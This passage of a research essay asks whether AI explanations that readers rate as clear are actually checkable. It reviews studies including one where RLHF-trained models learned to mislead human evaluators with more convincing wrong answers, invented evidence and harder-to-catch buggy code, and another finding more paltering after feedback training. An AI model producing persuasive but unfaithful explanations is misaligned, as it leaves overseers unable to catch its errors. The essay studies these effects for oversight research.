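| Program's short, correct trace | 4.86 | 2.31 |

The researchers also trained four small models on the same kinds of text. Participants had found R1's traces the hardest to follow, but training on them produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. Training on the program's traces did worst. The ratings only measure how understandable participants found the traces, and nobody tested whether they could predict an answer or find a mistake.

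The finding also doesn't establish that readable output has to be less accurate, because a developer could train a model on R1's traces and show users something else. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), a shorter paper on the same study, recommends this separation.

A closer measure of a legibility tax compares models trained on bare answers with models trained to write the program's kind of trace first. On the questions about time, writing the trace reduced accuracy from 60.3 to 52.9 percent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), but only from 82.9 to 82.0 percent for one with 8 billion. The effect also depended on the task. On a set of real search queries, writing the trace raised the smaller model's accuracy from 3.4 to 26.3 percent.

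A model can also learn a readable format without learning to fill it in correctly. After training on correct traces, the smaller model named the right time relation in only 47 percent of its own traces. On the museum question, it named the wrong relation but still quoted the right fact and gave the right answer. The people in the study rated the program's traces rather than the model's, so their high ratings don't show that they would have noticed such a mistake.

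### Unreadable traces and a faulty host

Some traces appear unreadable to anyone. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models on difficult science questions and had GPT-4o grade the legibility of their reasoning traces. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes produced unreadable passages followed by a readable answer. For example, DeepSeek-R1's trace for a chemistry question degenerated into phrases such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts".

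Jose also tested whether the unreadable text helped. When the model QwQ had to answer using only the part of its trace before the text became hard to read, its wrong answers increased by 36 percent. But the removed part may have contained useful steps among the nonsense, so the increase doesn't show that the nonsense helped. Across 100 attempts at each question, less legible traces were no more likely to lead to right answers, with an average correlation of only 0.06. If unreadable reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, developers might be able to prevent it without losing much accuracy.

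Much of the effect in R1 depended on which company hosted the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran Jose's code on the same questions through a different provider. R1's average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. At least a fifth of the original traces had scored 7 or more, but none of the new ones scored above 5. Wrong answers also fell, from 40.3 to 28.8 percent overall and from 78 to 48 percent on the questions where the original traces had been least legible.

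The original provider most likely set up the model incorrectly, which would explain both the nonsense and the lower accuracy, though no official version of R1 was still available for comparison. Jose agreed that the rerun was convincing and that his paper had not adequately supported some of its claims. He thought the QwQ results might still hold, but he was less confident in them.

Such a fault can distort measurements of both legibility and the legibility tax. Someone who compared the two sets of R1 traces without knowing about the providers would find that the more legible set was also more accurate, and might conclude that legibility improves accuracy. Researchers can guard against this by checking that each model reaches its expected accuracy before grading its traces.

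Not all unreadable reasoning comes from faulty hosting. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that several ways of training small models, especially with a lot of randomness in their output, produced high accuracy alongside nonsensical text. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* notes that researchers have observed illegible reasoning in OpenAI's models, but reports that it was difficult to reproduce in open models and that using language models as judges caused problems. In the rerun, for instance, GPT-4o gave one trace a 5 partly because readers might not know its chemical notation, though a chemist might have found the trace clear.

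### What each measure counts as legible

Anyone who claims that a model is legible, or that its legibility reduces accuracy only a little, should state which measure of legibility they used. Output can score well on any of these measures without giving readers the understanding that the claim implies.

| Measure | What counts as legible | How output could pass without being understood |
|---|---|---|
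| People judge solutions against the clock | They tell right solutions from wrong ones in the time allowed. | They solve the problem themselves, or learn what the model's wrong solutions usually look like. |
| A trained verifier scores solutions | It accepts right solutions and rejects wrong ones, including sneaky ones. | It relies on patterns in the wording that no person would notice or could use. |
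| A weaker model finishes a trace | It reaches the right answer from an incomplete trace. | It copies the steps it is given and would have followed a wrong trace just as readily. |
| People rate an explanation | They say that they can follow it and that it helped. | It is short and fluent, and they never have to predict an answer or find a mistake. |
| A language model grades readability | The text is grammatical, coherent and easy to follow. | It is a well-written argument for a wrong answer. |

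## Judging whether cheap legibility at high capability is real

A low legibility tax, such as the 0.1 points that Kim and Lee measured without human readers, doesn't show that people can check the output. Such low figures may become common as AI systems grow more capable, because fluent explanations can win readers over without helping them. The worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More capable systems write more convincing explanations.
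2. Developers and researchers often judge legibility by whether readers approve of an explanation or say they understand it.
3. Readers' approval can rise while their tested understanding stays the same.
4. The measured legibility tax can therefore fall as systems improve, even if the accuracy they must give up to produce output that people can really check does not.

The legibility tax can appear to fall because more capable systems explain more persuasively, even if their explanations are unfaithful. It may also fall because they explain better, which would be good news. Someone who has only the ratings can't tell which is happening.

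### The same system taxed two ways

Suppose a company's system answers 90 percent of contract questions correctly when the company puts no constraints on how it writes. The company then makes two more versions. The first lightly rewrites the answers and gets 89 percent right. Most of its readers (82 percent) say they understand the answers, but they do no better than guessing (50 percent) when asked whether a step in the reasoning contains a planted error. The company trains the second version to write reasoning that people can check. Its readers correctly judge 80 percent of the steps, but it answers only 76 percent of the questions correctly.

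The legibility tax depends on the standard of understanding a version must meet. Suppose the standard is 80 percent. If the company applies it to ratings, the lightly rewritten version passes and the tax is 90 − 89 = 1 point. If the company applies it to test scores, only the second version passes and the tax is 90 − 76 = 14 points.

Suppose the company repeats the exercise a year later with a better system, whose light rewriting is more fluent but no easier to check.

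| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without constraints | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy when lightly rewritten | 89% | 95% |
| Readers of the rewriting who say they understand | 82% | 90% |
| Their score on the test | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the version with a test score of 80% | 76% | 81% |
| Tax by ratings | 1 point | 0 points |
| Tax by tests | 14 points | 14 points |

The company could now report that legibility has become free, although readers of the rewritten answers still can't find a mistake.

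One 80 percent standard counts people and the other counts test answers, so the example shows that the choice of measure can decide the result, but not that ratings are 32 points too high. The 14 points are an upper estimate of the true tax, because a better training method might produce a version that is just as easy to check and more accurate.

Giving up a lot of accuracy for legibility can be worthwhile. Suppose readers of the 76 percent version can also judge whole answers correctly 80 percent of the time. Of 100 answers, 24 are wrong, and readers accept about 5 of those. Readers of the 89 percent version who accept everything accept 11 wrong answers. But readers of the 76 percent version also reject about 15 right answers, so the company would have to compare the harm done by the two kinds of mistake.

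### How often approval stands in for understanding

Researchers still judge explanations by whether readers approve of them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their own understanding and trust after reading a language model's explanations of visualisations of another AI system. In their written comments, 62.5 percent reported better understanding, more trust or both, but they could have reported this without having learned anything.

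*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) asked people to rate reasoning traces for clarity, ease of following and confidence. The traces they preferred also tended to lead other models to agree on an answer, which suggests that ratings carry some information about a trace. But ratings correlated more closely with the models' agreement than with their accuracy, so people may have been rewarding traces that argue firmly for one answer. The comparison covered only four combinations of models, too few to be conclusive.

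People's ratings of their own understanding can also stay fairly high as their actual understanding drops. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how often explanations of an AI system were correct and had people predict the system's decisions. When all the explanations were correct, 59 percent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That fell to 40 percent when 70 percent of the explanations were correct, and was still 37 percent when 55 percent were correct, although people's predictions had become much worse. Ratings and predictions were related only when the explanations were fully correct and participants predicted well, and the relationship was weak to moderate (correlations of 0.21 to 0.33).

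So ratings did respond to bad explanations, but too little to serve as a warning. A developer who saw agreement fall from 40 to 37 percent would not guess that the explanations had become much less reliable. The experiment degraded the explanations deliberately, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer trains a system to please its readers, which is closer to the concern.

### What training for approval did in 2024

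The best-known experiment on that question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

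The researchers tried this on two tasks with small, already dated models. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. For the reading task, the researchers replaced human readers with two different reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with their evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

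They then had people judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

| | Reading, reward from similar judgements | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
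|---|---|---|---|
| People's error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| People's error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in overall approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

The models' own accuracy hardly changed. People choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, more often than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

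A greater readiness to agree doesn't seem to explain the second reading result. The model was right about half the time both before and after training. Combined with the published rates, this implies that people accepted roughly 65 percent of right answers before training and 74 percent after, while their acceptance of wrong answers rose from 47 to 70 percent. That would mean d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 0.5 to about 0.1. The estimate is rough because the researchers calculated acceptance of wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both times.

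The programmers tried no less hard after the model's training, spending slightly longer on each program and writing slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of those tests, while the earlier model's typically failed the first. In this case, approval rose even though the trained model's programs were harder to read. They had fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so the programmers relied on testing instead of following the code.

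In the reading task, the earlier model sometimes defended one answer at the start and the other at the end, and people noticed. The trained model contradicted itself less, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Contradictions are among the flaws readers catch most easily, so training that removes them from wrong answers takes away one of the few warnings readers have.

### The dispute over the setup

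Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and published their objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but they argue that the experiment made misleading almost the only thing the model could learn.

The program cut the stories in the reading task so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions had no answer in the text the model received, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models never received the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

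They then repaired the version with general preferences by using a newer model that could read the full stories, letting it reason before answering, and giving the reward model the stories too. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the older model or on having it answer without reasoning first.

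Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique. They argued that many companies cut long inputs, and that they kept the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The second argument is partly convincing, since people often approve answers without opening the source. But their published paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention these choices.

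The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, so it is unknown how often people would have accepted the repaired model's wrong answers, which made up 28 percent of the total. Their rerun is good evidence that a model trained on approval can still learn to give correct answers, but weaker evidence about whether its remaining mistakes become more convincing. The worry about false comprehension depends on whether they do.

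The programming result has held up better. The program also shortened about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, though they didn't rerun that experiment with people. So the rise from 31.3 to 45.7 percent is still evidence that training for approval can make errors harder to catch, though it comes from one small study of old models with ten evaluators.

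*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a different measure. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80 percent of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. In a set of shopping conversations, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These results show that satisfaction and misleading language rose together, but not how many readers believed the claims.

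### Whether capable systems explain better

So approval can rise without understanding. It is less clear that more capable systems write more convincing explanations in the first place.

*Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, a 2026 post on an AI safety forum, argues that current models communicate poorly for their ability. It distinguishes articulacy, the ability to communicate precisely and readably, from truthfulness. Its examples come from the author's work with coding agents, which invented terms such as "3-submission backtest budget", used several names for the same thing, and wrote as if the reader had followed every step of their work. The post suggests that models write this way because their graders are often other models that can see the whole record of a task.

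If that is right, greater capability alone doesn't make explanations more convincing. It may make them worse, in which case readers won't have an illusion of understanding, because they know they haven't understood a phrase if they have to ask what it means.

The post recommends public tests of how clearly models communicate, which developers could use in training. Models that communicate clearly could report to people on what other models are doing, so people could keep supervising AI work for longer. A misleading report would be better evidence of dishonesty if people knew the model could write clearly. The post concedes that models that communicate better might also be more persuasive, and that smarter models may solve the problem without special effort.

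A more basic problem, according to one commenter, is that a test of clarity gives the same score to an unwelcome truth and a welcome falsehood if a model states both clearly. Training on such a test would reward whichever version readers accept more easily. Clarity is still useful, because nobody can check a claim they can't follow, but any such test has to include wrong answers and count how many of them readers reject. Another commenter doubts that weak models can stand in for human readers, because the models misunderstand different things from a person who is new to the task. That is also a reason to be cautious about rankings based on how well a weak model can finish a trace.

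More capable models may not explain things clearly without special effort. According to The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand where human learners struggle*, researchers asked more than 20 models, including GPT-5, to estimate how hard exam questions were for students, and the models did poorly. A writer who can't tell what readers find hard may leave out a step they need, and readers are bad at noticing missing steps.

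*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports the more hopeful finding. It asked models to edit a text so that their own answer about it would change, then checked whether the answer changed. Larger models succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.87 with size), and their edits fell more often on the words that people had marked as important.

This could mean that larger models can better identify what drives their answers, or only that they are better at the task. A larger model asked to turn a positive review into a negative one replaces the words of praise, then correctly classifies the new text as negative. It could do this without any information about its own workings, although the edit would still give the reader an accurate idea of how the model behaves.

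AI help can also improve tested understanding. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) addressed people's tendency to read more into an explanation than it contains, using explanations of a model for credit applications. In an experiment with 316 people, conversational guidance improved scores on comprehension questions. In the loan study, by contrast, people who talked to GPT-4 accepted most of the bad advice. The results may differ because the Navigator's conversations were meant to correct misreadings, rather than because of fluency.

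### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

The best evidence that people can learn from a system that far outperforms them comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They treated a pattern in its internal numbers as a candidate concept if it was consistently stronger in the lines of play AlphaZero chose than in the ones it rejected.

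The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the weaker version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because those concepts could be described as well in terms of human games as in terms of AlphaZero's.

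Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally they solved new ones. The 2025 version of the study gives these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
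| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2.

The study tested the players' understanding, since the puzzles were new and nobody told them which concept applied. AlphaZero also lost no accuracy, because the researchers didn't change the program. But they call the study a proof of concept. No comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles, so the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves than they normally would. The sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty.

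The study offers less support for fluent explanations than it may seem to. The researchers showed the players only AlphaZero's moves, with no reasons in words, partly to avoid the ways written descriptions can go wrong. The players were among the best in the world, and the researchers had already discarded almost everything that a weaker program couldn't learn. Even so, the players missed about half of the new puzzles. By the standard in the contract example, that would be a failure despite no loss in accuracy, so we can learn little from a small loss until someone has set the required level of understanding.

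### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, people can be sure of an answer without anyone understanding it. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step has to follow by fixed rules, and a computer can then check it. If the theorem stated in Lean is the one people meant to prove, the result is as certain as mathematical results get.

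In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof but could get little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

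The experts said this two weeks after the announcement, and human proofs of hard theorems can also take a long time to absorb. But their answers clearly show that they rated their understanding low while being confident that the result is right. Experts who can say they believe a result but don't follow it are not under an illusion of understanding. That illusion could arise later if a fluent rewrite of the proof made them feel that they followed it when they didn't.

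The computer's check may not apply to the text that people read. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, shows that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem probably still holds. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a reader who trusts the written argument because of the certificate is relying on an argument that the computer did not check.

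On 6 October OpenAI released far more material, 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). Many came with Lean proofs, but only about 42 percent of the main results had one, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, so readers of the unchecked manuscripts do have mistakes to find.

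Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding such results, and that people had already edited one of the papers to make it easier to read. Rewriting a finished proof takes people's time but doesn't make the theorem any less true, so a developer could truthfully report a legibility tax of zero for the rewritten proofs. Checking whether mathematicians had understood them would still require a test, such as asking them to prove a related theorem or find a step that someone had altered.

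### When a bad reason hides a good judgement

A good explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer, but a demand for reasons can also lead them to reject a right one. Suppose an experienced radiologist feels that a scan looks wrong, based on the thousands she has seen before, but can't put into words why. Pressed for a reason, she points to a faint shadow. A colleague shows that the shadow is harmless, and they both drop the matter, even though the shadow was never why she was worried.

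An AI system's post-hoc explanation can fail in the same way. If its answer comes from a pattern it can't state, the answer may be right even though the reason it gives is weak. A reader who correctly refutes the reason may then reject the better judgement. A system or person restricted to answers it can defend in words will also do worse wherever its unstated judgement is better than its arguments, and this loss is another form of legibility tax.

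This doesn't mean people should believe whatever a capable system tells them. The radiologist could say that she can't explain her suspicion but that such suspicions have been right more than half the time, and her colleague could check that record. People can likewise check an AI system's accuracy on similar cases, which is more useful than a reason invented to satisfy the listener.

### What to expect as capability grows

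Researchers could distinguish three possibilities by giving successive AI systems the same tasks and testing their explanations on similar readers. If, as feared, greater capability mainly makes explanations more persuasive, readers' ratings should rise while their test scores stay flat. If better systems explain better, both should rise. If capable systems increasingly write for other machines, both should fall, and readers should recognize that they don't understand.

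| Effect of greater capability | Rated understanding | Tested understanding | Gap between them | Tax at a fixed test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations become more persuasive only | Rises | Stays flat | Widens | Does not fall |
| Explanations become easier to check | Rises | Rises | Stays the same or narrows | Falls |
| Output becomes harder for people to read | Falls | Falls | Stays small | Rises |

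More than one of these effects can occur at once. If the share of readers who say they understand rose from 60 to 80 percent while test scores rose from 50 to 60, the gap would double from 10 to 20 points even though readers had learned something. A widening gap therefore suggests that ratings have become less reliable, but it doesn't prove that cheap legibility is false. The tax at a fixed test score is better evidence of whether cheap legibility is real.

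People give more capable systems harder work, so test scores could fall just because the subject is more difficult. If researchers keep only the old tasks, newer systems may solve nearly all of them, leaving few errors to catch. Researchers need both a fixed set of tasks and a set near the limit of each system's ability.

### A study that could decide

Some recent studies have parts of the right design. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) studied people working with an agent's changes to a spreadsheet, a current kind of AI output. After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why, and the researchers measured depth of understanding by counting the relevant segments in each explanation. They also recorded how many problems participants found and fixed. These measures are much better than a rating alone, but counting segments may favour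 people who talk more. The study also wasn't designed to compare generations of systems.

*PatchLens* (2026), a study of tools that show non-experts how language models work, gave participants a 13-question knowledge test and then had them rate their understanding of the nine learning objectives it covered. Researchers can therefore compare test results and ratings topic by topic. But because participants took the test first, their ratings may understate the illusion of understanding that readers would have in ordinary use.

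A decisive study would take three generations of systems from one developer and collect three versions of each system's output: its normal writing, a light rewrite for fluency, and a version written so that people can check it. The researchers would measure the accuracy of all nine versions on a large set of tasks with known answers. These could be programs with hidden tests or mathematical results with Lean proofs, as long as someone has confirmed that each Lean proof matches the text.

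They would then assign readers at random to one version or to the answers alone, and give everyone the same time limit. The readers should know the subject but be unable to solve the tasks in the time allowed, or they could ignore the explanation. A smaller group with much more time would show whether the others had failed to understand or had just run out of time.

Each reader would judge a mixture of four kinds of output:

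- right answers with sound reasoning
- right answers with a weak reason, to find out whether readers throw away good judgements
- answers with an error that the researchers have planted
- wrong answers that the system produced by itself

The last kind is essential because planted errors, though researchers know exactly where they are, may be easier to find than the system's own. Training for approval removes the mistakes that people notice, as it did in the programming experiment, so the ones that remain are the hardest to catch. A study with only planted errors could report good test scores for a system whose real mistakes almost everyone misses. To make planted errors more realistic, researchers could have the system rewrite the altered reasoning until it reads smoothly, then check that the error is still there.

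The study would have to be large. To tell a score of 50 percent from one of 60 percent reliably, researchers need about 390 independent judgements in each group. To show that a ten-point improvement in one generation is missing in the next, they need about twice as many per group, and even more when each person gives several judgements, because those aren't independent. Most experiments on language-model explanations have been far too small for this.

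For each generation, the researchers would set a required test score before seeing the data, then find the most accurate version that reaches it. The score should require good detection of the system's own errors as well as planted ones. If the accuracy lost at that score shrinks from one generation to the next, more capable systems really do give up less accuracy to be legible. If it shrinks only when the researchers use ratings instead of test scores, as in the contract example, readers have become easier to satisfy but no better at checking.
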